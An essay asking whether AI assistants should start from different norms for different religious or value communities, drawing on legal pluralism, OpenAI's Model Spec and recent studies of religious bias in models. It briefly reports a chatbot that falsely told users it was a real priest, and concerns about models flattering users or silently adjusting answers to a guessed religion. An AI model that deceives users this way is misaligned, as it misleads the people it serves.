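# Should AI assistants follow different norms for different communities? Lessons from plural legal systems

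## The question and the terms it needs

Some countries apply different family laws to different religious communities. In India, Hindus, Muslims and Parsis marry and divorce under different rules, and in Israel and Lebanon, religious courts decide many questions about who is married to whom. Within each country, these communities answer to the same police and tax office, and only their family law differs.

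AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now receive questions about marriage, obedience, money and faith that people once took to a priest, an aunt or a family lawyer. The companies that build these assistants must decide how they will answer people whose communities disagree about such things. An assistant could start from the same norms for everyone, or it could start from different norms for users from different communities under one state, as in plural family law. The question is whether assistants should take the second approach.

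A default is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said otherwise. For example, an assistant might by default add "see a doctor" to answers about chest pain, but drop the line once a hospital tells it that only cardiologists use the system. A hard rule is one that no user or business can switch off, such as refusing to help build a nerve agent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sorts its rules into several levels of authority, but the question needs only these two.

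A value community is a group whose members share norms about how to live, such as a religious, ethnic or ideological community. A community default is a default that applies to a user because a person or program has classified the user as a member of a value community. The norm may be bad or may misrepresent what the community holds, and, separately, the user may not belong to the community.

### A question from a woman of 19

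Suppose a 19-year-old woman grew up in a strict religious community, and her parents have found her a husband. She asks an assistant whether she must accept the marriage and what happens if she leaves.

"Must" has several meanings here. The law of most states does not require her to accept, since a valid marriage needs her consent. Her community's norms may require great deference to her parents, though many traditions that arrange marriages also treat the bride's consent as essential. She may also be asking what she ought to do, all things considered. "Leaves" is also ambiguous. She could mean leaving the engagement, her parents' house or the community, and the consequences range from a month of anger to the loss of nearly everyone she knows.

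A general default might start with her legal right to refuse, ask whether she is safe and give her a helpline number. A community default might start with what her tradition teaches about parents and marriage, suggest she talk to an elder she trusts, and mention the law afterwards. Both answers could be accurate, but they differ in emphasis and in what and whom she hears about first, which could matter a great deal to a frightened 19-year-old.

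### Four ways an assistant's norms can vary

Her answer could differ from somebody else's for four quite different reasons.

- The country. Localization means adapting an assistant to a country's language, law and customs. Everyone in the country gets the same version: the woman, her parents and the neighbours of another faith.
- The business deploying the assistant. A women's shelter and a seminary could both build on the same model and give it opposite instructions. The norms then depend on whose service she opened.
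- The user's own setting. She can ask for an answer from within her faith, or ask the assistant to leave religion out of it.
- The user's community. She has set nothing and the business has set nothing. The assistant takes her for a member, perhaps from her name, her vocabulary or an earlier conversation, and starts from the community's norms.

Only the last is a community default. The other three are easier to defend, because she chose the setting or the service, or because the country's law applies to her whatever she believes. But the line between a setting and a community default can blur. A user who names her religion once, while opening an account, has used a setting. If the company applies that answer to every question she asks about sex, money and marriage for the next five years, it comes close to deciding for her.

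### Legal pluralism, and the trouble with its edges

Legal pluralism, the presence of more than one body of law or binding norms in one society, is common. *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences* (Tamanaha, 2023) cites an estimate by Holzinger, Kern and Kromrey that 57 per cent of the world's people live in societies that recognize both state law and customary law.

John Griffiths, a sociologist of law at Groningen, distinguished weak from strong legal pluralism in "What is Legal Pluralism?" (Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law, 1986), and most later writers use or attack his distinction. He was arguing against "legal centralism", the belief that law is and should be the state's alone and the same for everyone. Legal pluralism is weak when the state itself commands different bodies of law for different groups, and strong when legal orders of separate origin coexist within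 one social group, whether or not any state acknowledges them. In *Legal Pluralism* (1988), an anthropologist's survey of the field, Merry writes that the weak kind usually divides people by ethnicity, religion, nationality or geography, and that all its parallel regimes depend on the state legal system.

Muslim marriage in Britain is an example of strong pluralism. According to Tamanaha, more than half of Islamic marriages in the United Kingdom have no civil registration, and in 2020 an appeal court ruled such a marriage a "non-marriage". The Islamic Council of Europe has ruled in a fatwa that a civil divorce granted at the wife's request does not dissolve the religious marriage. A woman can therefore be divorced under civil law while the council still considers her married.

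Any competent answer to the 19-year-old woman would mention facts of this kind where they apply, because they are part of what happens if she leaves. An assistant can report a community's norms to her without a community default, which would make those norms the starting point of the answer. An AI company that wrote such defaults would be closer to Griffiths's weak pluralism, in which one authority issues different norms to different groups and can withdraw them.

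Griffiths did not think weak legal pluralism deserved the name. He argued that every legal system has different rules for situations it classes as different. For example, merchants may buy and sell under commercial law while everyone else uses the general law of contract, and nothing in the world itself determines whether the two kinds of sale are really the same. Gordon Woodman disagreed. He pointed out that state law often does govern behavior, so its classifications are social facts too, and he counted both the weak and strong kinds as legal pluralism. Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objected that the distinction treats the state as a single, unified body clearly separated from society.

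The same problem arises with AI assistants. Equal treatment means treating people alike when their situations are alike in the respects that matter. Suppose a believer and an unbeliever type the same sentence about the same kind of marriage and get different answers. If their beliefs put them in different situations, this is as compatible with equal treatment as a separate rule for merchants. If not, the assistant has treated the believer differently because of her religion.

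Brian Tamanaha, a legal theorist at Washington University in St Louis, makes the more damaging criticism that legal pluralism has no clear boundary. Merry had already asked where law ends and mere social life begins. *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* (Tamanaha, 2021) shows that theorists who define law by its function, the ordering of social groups, end up including habits, morals and etiquette. One of them has found law in people waiting in line. Those who define law by its form, as a system of rules with institutions to apply them, end up including universities, sports leagues and criminal gangs. Griffiths eventually conceded the point and concluded that sociologists would do better to drop the word "law" from their theories and speak of "normative pluralism". His late essay *What is sociology of law?* (Griffiths, 2017) defines the field's subject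 as social control, "legal" or otherwise.

Tamanaha's own modest remedy is to treat as law whatever people conventionally recognize as law. This includes French law but not the internal rules of Saint Laurent. It also includes religious law, because believers recognize it as law. He would call the rules that companies impose on their users private regulation, which is like law in many respects but is not law. By this test, many of the rules a strict religious community lives by are law, but nothing in an AI company's rulebook is.

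The term "value community" has the same boundary problem. Vegans share norms about how to live, and so do libertarians and some online forums. A wide definition includes thousands of communities, most of which have no body that could state their norms. Limiting the term to communities with recognized religious or customary law makes it easier to apply but leaves out people whose convictions are just as serious.

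### Law that follows the person

Personal law applies to people according to the community they belong to, while territorial law applies to everyone within a border. Most people in Europe now take territorial law for granted, but it was not always the rule there.

Around the year 500 the Burgundians, a Germanic people, ruled a kingdom along the Rhône where many of their subjects were Romans. The Ames Foundation's *Class Outline — Lecture 4* (2024), from a legal history course at Harvard, compares the kingdom's two codes. The king ordered judges to try Romans by Roman law, and cases between a Burgundian and a Roman by the king's own laws. Two women in the same town could face very different consequences for leaving their husbands. Under the Roman code a wife could divorce her husband against his will if she proved him a killer, a poisoner or a violator of graves, and could then keep her marriage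 gift. Under the Burgundian code a wife who left her husband was to be "smothered in mire", while a husband could divorce his wife without cause by paying the marriage price again and a fine of twelve solidi.

By 817 Agobard of Lyons was complaining that five men might walk or sit together and no two of them would have the same law. Guterman (1990), in *The Principle of the Personality of Law in the Germanic Kingdoms*, reads this as a description of the personal-law system at its height. Agobard wanted a single law and a single faith. Edward Gibbon called the proposal foolish in note 69 to chapter 38 of the *Decline and Fall*, but territorial law eventually replaced personal law.

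The Ottoman Empire kept personal law much longer. The religious leaders of its Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish communities, known as millets, ran courts for marriage, divorce and much of inheritance, while the sultan's government handled taxation and serious crime. Christians and Jews could also take many disputes to an Islamic court, and some did when its rules suited them better. Historians disagree about how uniform these arrangements were before the nineteenth century. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends rights for cultural minorities, has used the millets as an example of a system in which groups tolerated each other but dissenters within a group had little protection.

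### Three kinds of pluralism in AI design

Engineers use "pluralism" differently, to mean ways of building a model that serves people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three such ways.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question *x*, a set written *W*(*x*), and no others. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it, and designers may add restrictions for safety. The woman of 19 would read what her tradition holds, what its reformers hold and what a secular adviser would tell her. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which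 answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

Steerable pluralism means designing a model to answer from a chosen group's point of view. The model receives the question *x* together with an attribute *a*, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and returns an answer consistent with *a*. Sorensen and colleagues warn that somebody must decide which attributes are acceptable, and that broad attributes encourage stereotyping and obscure differences among the people they describe.

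Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If 70 per cent of that population thought a daughter should accept her parents' choice, about 70 per cent of the model's answers would tell her to accept it. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the advice any one person received would depend largely on chance. Sorensen and colleagues note that the model would also give a common opinion often even when it is harmful. They ask whose distribution a general-purpose assistant ought to match, but do not answer the question.

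Of the three, a community default needs steerable pluralism. But the definition doesn't specify who supplies *a*. The same mechanism is a user setting if the woman supplies *a* and a community default if the company supplies it because of who it thinks she is. Showing that models can be steered well would therefore not show that anyone but the user should steer them. Overton pluralism has an advantage here because it can show her the view of her community without anyone first deciding that she belongs to it.

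### How far the comparison with law goes

The comparison with law is weak in several places, most obviously on coercion. In Merry's survey, the state legal system remains the ultimate source of coercive power even where many other norms operate. A family court can refuse a divorce or take away a child, but an assistant has no such power, and the woman of 19 is free to ignore it.

Berman (2018), in *Global Legal Pluralism as a Normative Project*, argues that people absorb legal norms, find them persuasive and follow them from habit even where nobody enforces them. Berman had mainly international law in mind, which is backed by courts and treaties, so the argument applies only partly to AI assistants. More direct support comes from experiments, cited by Sorensen and colleagues, in which advice from language models affected users' later judgments. An assistant probably has much less influence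 than a court, but it can reach a user before any court does, while she is still making up her mind.

A company is also not a state, and making rules that resemble law does not give it a state's authority. Tamanaha gives examples of such private rule-making: Twitter and Facebook shut out a sitting American president, and Google had ruled on more than 845,000 requests under the European "right to be forgotten" by the time he wrote. A parliament that keeps a separate family law for a minority can point to elections in which the minority voted and to judges who can review the result. An AI company has customers, but it may never have consulted the community whose norms it applies. This lack of authority seems a stronger objection to community defaults than the lack of coercion, because it applies even if the defaults are mild.

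A user can also switch to another product in a minute, whereas a Burgundian wife could not choose another legal code. This makes a bad default much less serious, provided the user knows about it and other products have different defaults. A litigant under personal law usually knew which law the judge was applying, but a user who isn't told she has been given a community default has no reason to look elsewhere.

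The comparison holds best for the practical problems an authority faces when it sets different rules for different groups. Merry, drawing on Griffiths, lists what states have had to decide: which group a person belongs to, how that person can come under a different law, which subjects the group's law covers, what to do when the parties come from different groups, and what the group's rules are. A company that set different defaults for different communities would face all of these problems, since none depends on police or prisons. Courts have left a long record of attempts to solve them.

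Several terms come from that record. Assignment means treating a person as a member of a community, whoever decides it and on whatever evidence. It can go against the person's wishes. Merry mentions educated Africans under colonial rule who resented having courts judge them by African law when they wanted European law. Formal exit is permission to leave a community, and effective exit is the ability to leave without unbearable hardship. The woman of 19 very likely has formal exit, but whether she has effective exit depends on money, a place to sleep and whether her sisters will still speak to her. She may also belong to an internal minority, a group within a community that the community's norms disadvantage, such as women, dissenters, children or gay members.

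A universal right is a right that a person holds whatever her community. The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, for example, recognizes that women have the same right as men to enter and dissolve a marriage. The floor is the set of rights and protections that no community's norms may weaken. For an assistant, the floor could include hard rules. One might be that no community default can permit the assistant to tell the 19-year-old woman that the law obliges her to marry. Colonial governments also set a floor. British officials in Africa enforced customary law unless they found it "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience", and the officials, not the people living under that law, decided what was repugnant.

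## How far today's assistants already vary their behavior

Judging by OpenAI's documents, ChatGPT does not apply community defaults. But it does adjust its answers to what it knows about a user, even when she hasn't asked it to and may not notice. Something close to a community default could therefore arise even if no one at OpenAI wrote one.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025), and the current version, of 29 October 2026, keeps those levels.

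### Who can override what

| Level | OpenAI's rules at this level | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or physical harm | Nobody |
| System | Rules that may vary with the product or with a user's age | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Defaults for businesses that build on the model | Developers, by explicit instruction |
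| User | Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone and style | Users and developers, explicitly or by implication |

Businesses and users also give instructions, and each has the authority level of whoever wrote it. Before answering, the model is supposed to gather every instruction that might apply, from the Spec and from the conversation. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes, and follow the rest. Web pages the model opens and text the user pastes in have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some.

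Suppose a seminary builds an assistant on OpenAI's model and instructs it to answer questions about marriage from its church's teaching. Objectivity is only a user-level default, so the seminary may override it. A student who asks for a neutral answer may not get one, because the seminary's instruction outranks hers. The root rules still protect her because the seminary cannot override them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the root and system levels "hard rules". Root rules are the closest thing in the Spec to a floor, but they don't include truthfulness, because a user can explicitly ask for something else.

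OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, with stricter limits on matters such as sexualized roleplay and dangerous activities. OpenAI itself assigns users to this group, partly by predicting their age. Unlike a community default, the teenage rules add to the protections everyone gets, and they are justified by young people's developmental needs rather than a group's values. Still, they show that a large assistant can apply different norms to different classes of user in the same country.

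### How a community default could get in

The room for variation is in the guidelines, which OpenAI lets "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" override without any instruction from the user. In OpenAI's harmless example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing.

The 19-year-old woman whose parents have found her a husband asked ChatGPT last month about the rules of a fast, and once asked how to address a clergyman in a letter. If those questions are stored in its memory, the model may treat her as an observant member of her community. When she asks about the marriage, it might write more formally, use her tradition's terms and assume that her parents' approval matters to her. She might welcome these changes, but she didn't choose them, and she can correct the guess only if she notices it.

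OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. This seems right for most purposes, since few people want to give explicit instructions before the model will change its formatting. But the same flexibility lets the model guess who a user is, and guessing someone's religion is more serious than guessing whether they want bullet points.

The October 2026 version gives such guesses more attention. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with guidelines still weak defaults that context can override. He also describes several new pages on context. The model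 should use a person's history to adjust its answers, but it should not overgeneralize from it, let it override the details of a request or reveal private information. Where possible, it should use this information "silently or naturally".

An assistant that adjusts its answers to a user's religion without telling her avoids the annoyance of starting every reply with "because you are Catholic." But she may never learn that it applied a default, so her freedom to switch products is much less useful.

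OpenAI's new default on social norms may also allow its models to vary their behavior by community. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the default as following "relevant social and professional norms", as part of acting with care. For a woman in a strict community, the relevant norms could be her family's or those of the wider society. If the model follows her family's, it has in effect adopted a community default. OpenAI probably intended the default for more ordinary matters, such as how to write to a colleague.

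### What OpenAI rules out

Under the 2025 Spec, customization, personalization and localization may never override anything above the guideline level unless the law requires it. A community default is a kind of personalization, so in ChatGPT it could change tone and style but should not affect truthfulness or objectivity.

In defending this line in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that user-level defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to say so, which keeps the change visible. It has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through the system messages it adds to conversations.

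The October 2026 version comes closest to an outright ban. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one "merely from what it thinks they want to hear", Newsroom America reports. In a related passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency and risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

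How far this ban reaches depends on the word "merely". The rule seems aimed mainly at flattery. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects it with the growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. A model that gave the 19-year-old a religious answer to please her would clearly break the rule. A model that did so because she had mentioned her faith many times might have better evidence for its choice. But mentioning a faith is not the same as asking for advice from within it, and the more natural reading of the rule is that she would still have to ask.

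These limits bind OpenAI's own consumer products. The company encourages businesses that build on its models to respect the limit on personalization, but does not require it. A dating service or a bank could therefore add community defaults to an OpenAI model, as long as it followed the root and system rules and OpenAI's usage policies.

OpenAI addresses differences between countries in a separate statement, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It opens by saying that useful AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", but its commitments are much narrower. Localization may change an answer's language and tone, but not its substance or the balance of its facts. If a country's law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It must also mark anything added. The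 pilot the company names, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. It adapts to Estonia as a whole and does not sort Estonians by belief.

When a government demands that an assistant omit something, the user sees a notice, but the assistant may also adjust the tone of the same answer based on a guess about her religion, without telling her.

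### Trying the rules on real questions

OpenAI wrote its distinction between tone and substance for countries, but it is a fair guide for communities too, because the underlying rule also covers personalization.

Some cases are easy. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how old the Earth is, and his earlier conversations suggest that he believes it is about six thousand years old. The model may be tactful, but it should give him the same answer it gives everyone else, which is four and a half billion years. It can explain the young-earth account if he asks for it.

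A harder case is a woman who asks, "Do I have to marry the man my parents chose?" A community default could change the warmth of the reply, the terms it uses for her parents and clergy, and how much it explains about customs she already knows. The reply could not leave out her legal right to refuse or present her parents' authority as legally binding. If she seems to be in danger, she must get the same safety information as anyone else, since OpenAI promises easy access to it in ChatGPT.

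The right order for the reply remains unclear. Suppose it begins with what her tradition teaches about honoring parents, then suggests an elder she might talk to, and reaches her right to refuse in the fifth paragraph. Most people would say the balance has changed even though every fact is there, because a frightened reader may stop after the second paragraph. The localization statement has no test for balance. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec, that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases, applies here. The general and community answers to this woman differ mostly in order and emphasis, so the existing rules give the least guidance on what matters most for her.

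Another user asks whether it is wrong to move in with her boyfriend. Her question involves few facts that the model could present unevenly, and a promise about facts does not obviously cover a moral judgment, so the objectivity default has to guide the answer. Under it, ChatGPT should describe the main views unless she asks for one of them. A community default would break this rule if it simply told her that moving in was a sin because she seemed to be a churchgoer, or that it was fine because she seemed not to be.

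The rules have a different effect where the state has personal law. In most of India, a Hindu wife and a Muslim wife who ask how to get a divorce need different answers, because different statutes govern their marriages. The substance of the answer has to vary with the community here, and this is consistent with objectivity because the law is a fact about each woman's situation. But the model should ask her which law she married under rather than infer it from her name, since an Indian couple of any religion can marry under the Special Marriage Act, a civil statute with its own rules for divorce.

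### What the models actually do

All of this describes intended behavior, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Its March 2026 account explains that, among other reasons, training can teach behavior nobody wanted, and a model can do the right thing in training for the wrong reasons. A model could therefore learn to treat believers differently without any rule requiring it. Studies of religious bias try to measure this, among other things.

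OpenAI's published Model Spec Evals use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. A good overall score on such a test would be weak evidence about community defaults. Finding those defaults would require sending the same question from accounts with different religious histories and comparing what the answers say and in what order.

Other companies may draw the line in a different place from OpenAI, or less sharply. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, report that developers around the world have begun to publish documents like OpenAI's, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on rules of action. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgment, so it is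 harder to predict what Claude would do with a user's religious history.

### Assistants built for one faith

Some developers build for a single community from the start. The chatbot hyder.ai is for Shia Muslims. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, answers questions about Catholic teaching and cites Church documents. Religious authorities have built such services too. In 2019 Dubai's department of Islamic affairs opened Virtual Ifta, an automated service for fatwas, or religious rulings. It began with questions about prayer.

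Users of these products choose a community by choosing the product, so nobody has to classify them. An atheist can ask Magisterium AI what the Church teaches about annulment and remain an atheist, much as Ottoman Christians could use an Islamic court without converting. These products are also labeled with the norms they follow, unlike a general assistant that infers norms from a user's history.

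A label also helps when something goes wrong. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot presented as a priest called Father Justin. It told some users that it was a real priest. Catholics objected, and within days the group changed the character to a layman. The people who complained knew what the chatbot was supposed to represent and whom to complain to. A believer who received a garbled version of her church's teaching from a general assistant might assume it was an ordinary mistake, or never find out.

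Users do not always choose their own assistant. A religious school can give one to its pupils, and parents can install one on their daughter's phone and block the others. If the service runs on an OpenAI model, the developer's instructions take priority over hers, so she may be unable to get a neutral answer from the only assistant she has. A faith-specific product could therefore restrict her more than a community default in ChatGPT, which she could override by asking.

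### Religious advisers and a single average

Large AI companies have begun to consult religious leaders, but apparently to improve one set of norms for everyone. According to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It did not list the traditions, and it hoped to add more. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI that the moral questions AI raises "are not questions a lab can answer." He credited religious traditions with carrying those questions for millennia.

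Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, attended a meeting at Anthropic with Christians of different denominations. She thought the company engaged with religion more rigorously than the other technology companies she had talked to. This is one participant's impression of the quality of the discussion, and it doesn't show what Anthropic changed in Claude afterwards.

Fortune describes the usual goal of such efforts as an aggregate of moral ideas. The anthropologist Webb Keane thinks people who pursue this goal mistake religion for a rule book. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The "or whatever" suggests that he was not proposing a method. Taken literally, though, his remark implies the same defaults for everyone rather than different defaults for each community, because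 an average gives every user the same norms.

It would also give small communities almost no influence. Suppose we could score, from 0 to 10, how far a daughter should defer to her parents about marriage. A community of 16 million people says 9, and the rest of a world of 8 billion says 3. If everyone counts equally, the average is 3.012. The assistant's advice would barely reflect that community's view, even though its members were counted. Different weights would give a different number, and Altman did not say who should choose the weights.

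The Model Spec does not prescribe averaging either. An assistant that followed its objectivity default would tell the 19-year-old that her community and most other people disagree about how much her parents' wishes should count, and would leave the decision to her. An assistant that averaged these views would recommend slightly more deference than most of the world thinks right and far less than her community does, a position that perhaps nobody holds.

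## The argument for community defaults, premise by premise

Under OpenAI's rules, a user who wants advice from within her faith has to ask for it. People who think an assistant should give such advice by default can make their case in four premises.

1. No default is neutral. An assistant that answers everybody from the same norms is still answering from somebody's norms.
2. People's communities give their choices meaning, so a default foreign to a person's community burdens her.
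3. Individual settings do not cure this, because few people change defaults and a new user has no history.
4. A company can confine the variation to matters on which communities may differ without harming others.

If all four premises hold, an assistant should start from the norms of the user's community on the matters that premise 4 allows. The argument also assumes that a company can tell which community a user belongs to and what norms that community holds. That is a large assumption, but the premises are worth testing even if we grant it.

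### Premise 1: no default is neutral

Two studies from May 2026 are relevant to this premise. Both come from a consortium of American universities with religious ties, including Brigham Young and Notre Dame.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty et al., 2026) tested whether models treat a religious conversion the same way in both directions. A simulated user told the model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn to another, and would like its thoughts. The researchers then swapped the two religions and asked again. They used 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, and tested all 182 ordered pairs on 20 models, for a total of 3,640 replies. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), and its scores agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

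For each religion *r*, write *J*(*r*) for a model's mean score when somebody wants to join and *L*(*r*) for its mean score when somebody wants to leave. A model's asymmetry is the average size of the gap over all *R* = 14 affiliations:

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) Σ |*J*(*r*) − *L*(*r*)|

No model scored zero, the score for treating joining and leaving alike for every religion. On average, the models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism and disfavored atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model encouraged leaving were 58 per cent higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for the Catholic Church, and the odds that it encouraged joining were 67 per cent lower. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while the others tended to encourage them.

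Israelsen and colleagues rightly decline to call this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. A careful friend might say the same. To score zero, the model would have to withhold the warning or find something equally discouraging to say about Judaism, and neither would make it neutral. The disagreement between models is more telling. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavored it. These models presumably learned much the same facts about Buddhism, so some of the difference probably comes from how each company trained its model.

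The other study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), measured how often models leave religion out of their answers. The researchers put 150 everyday ethical questions, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity, to 27 models. Another model then checked each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, so a single mention of prayer counted. The average score was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve. The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults to rate 10 questions each for whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, and the typical rating was "maybe".

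The study's design widened the gap. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most, so the "one in twelve" figure comes from questions chosen partly because the models left religion out of their answers. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, which may differ from what they want from a machine. Expecting religion in an answer is also weak evidence that the answer needs it. Respondents often expected some in reply to "How old is the universe?", and the models lost marks for giving only the scientific age. One reply printed as an example of leaving religion out, from GPT-5.4 to somebody who regrets the past year, does suggest talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper is also inconsistent about grief, which its abstract lists among the neglected topics and its results section lists among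 the higher-scoring ones.

Even with these caveats, an assistant that sends people with troubled marriages to therapists and hardly ever to clergy has taken a position on where people should seek help. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and they suspect that nobody chose this position.

A third study, *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), tries to describe this default using 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and, as a control, secular philosophy. Two AI judges scored the advice of five models from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would say). When the user did not name a tradition, the average was +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. The researchers call this pattern a "secular therapeutic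 default", which treats guilt as a symptom to relieve and a vow as open to renegotiation. In one case, a new employee planned to miss Friday congregational prayer for a weekly meeting. The model Inkling correctly explained that the prayer is an obligation, then told him that only he could decide whether deferring it was acceptable. Many imams would object to that advice, though many secular counselors would give it. The researchers listed such habits by reading failed answers, without blind coding, so the list is better evidence that the default has distinctive habits than of exactly what they are.

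Legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that training makes the majority's ways of knowing the baseline and every other way a deviation. Developers train models on internet text, where the languages and assumptions of dominant cultures prevail. Training compresses this text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Companies then adjust what the model says without changing what it has learned. A religious school can choose the books in its library, but it cannot train its own large model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it buys one that already has the majority's baseline.

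Most people in the world identify with a religion, so a secular baseline reflects only the majority of people who publish online, especially in English. The claim that training fixes the baseline for good also looks too strong. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged −0.16 on the Catholic and Sunni dilemmas when it was told nothing about the user, and +0.83 when Kadous and colleagues gave it a one-page guide to the tradition. The model already had the knowledge and needed only a page of text to apply it. Abiri and Towfigh could answer that the minority still has to supply the page. But they hold that changing a model's outputs cannot repair the harm and that law must apply to the training itself. If they are right, a community default would not repair the harm either.

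One objection to premise 1 is that neutrality comes in degrees. A default that mentions clergy among the people worth talking to is less partial than one that never does, even if neither is perfectly neutral. Defenders can accept this and still say that any single default will be closer to some users' views than to others'. That seems true, at least for personal and moral advice. But it supports community defaults less than defenders might hope, because a default written for Catholics will not be neutral among Catholics, and the same evidence would justify improving the general default for everyone.

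### Premise 2: a foreign default is a burden

The second premise draws on Kymlicka's defense of minority rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) sets out. A person can run her own life only if she has an adequate range of options. Her culture supplies the options and gives them their meaning, so Kymlicka calls it a "context of choice". Her self-respect also depends partly on how much others respect her group. Members of the majority get all this automatically, because schools and offices already use their language and public holidays follow their calendar. Members of a minority do not, through no choice of their own. Kymlicka concludes that society owes them some protection, as it owes help to people born poor.

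An assistant could be part of these surroundings, as a school is. The 19-year-old woman may hardly see "set a boundary with your parents" as an option, but asking an aunt to tell the other family that she needs another year may be a familiar and honorable way out. If an assistant following the general default never suggests asking an aunt, the woman has fewer usable choices, even though the default's designers wanted to give her more.

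Kymlicka's theory fits AI assistants only loosely. He gives the strongest rights to indigenous peoples and national minorities, whom a larger state absorbed by force, and weaker ones to immigrants, who in his view chose to move. His theory would offer little support for giving vegans or libertarians their own norms. Kymlicka also values a culture because it supports its members' choices, so he does not defend norms that a group uses to restrict those choices.

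The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in his 1992 article *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*. He accepts that people make choices using materials their culture gives them, but denies that these materials must all come from one culture. He uses the novelist Salman Rushdie as a model of a self made from many sources, and warns that in the real world "communities do not come ready-packaged". The 19-year-old may have taken her idea of marriage from her grandmother, Korean television dramas and a biology teacher, but a community default would give her only the part that came from her grandmother.

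Kymlicka replied to Waldron that people who borrow widely from other cultures usually do so from within one society, in its language and through its institutions. An American who eats Chinese food and reads German fairy tales to a child is enjoying what American culture offers. This is a fair reply when the culture has its own schools, courts and newspapers. But it counts against premise 2 when the communities share a state, because by the same reasoning the woman's context of choice is the whole society she grew up in, including the parts her parents dislike.

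Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, attacked the idea of burden itself in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He argued that equal opportunity depends on which options are objectively open to a person. In his view, a law on the slaughter of animals leaves Jews and Muslims with the same options as everyone else, although their beliefs limit which options they will take. He also argued that if the reason for a rule is good enough, everyone should obey it without exemptions, and if it is not, legislators should usually drop the rule.

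His dilemma applies well to assistants. If "set a boundary with your parents" is poor opening advice for a devout daughter, it may be poor opening advice for anybody whose family the assistant knows nothing about, and the solution would be a better general default. And if the default answer includes a line about forced marriage because some users are in danger, the devout daughter needs that line too.

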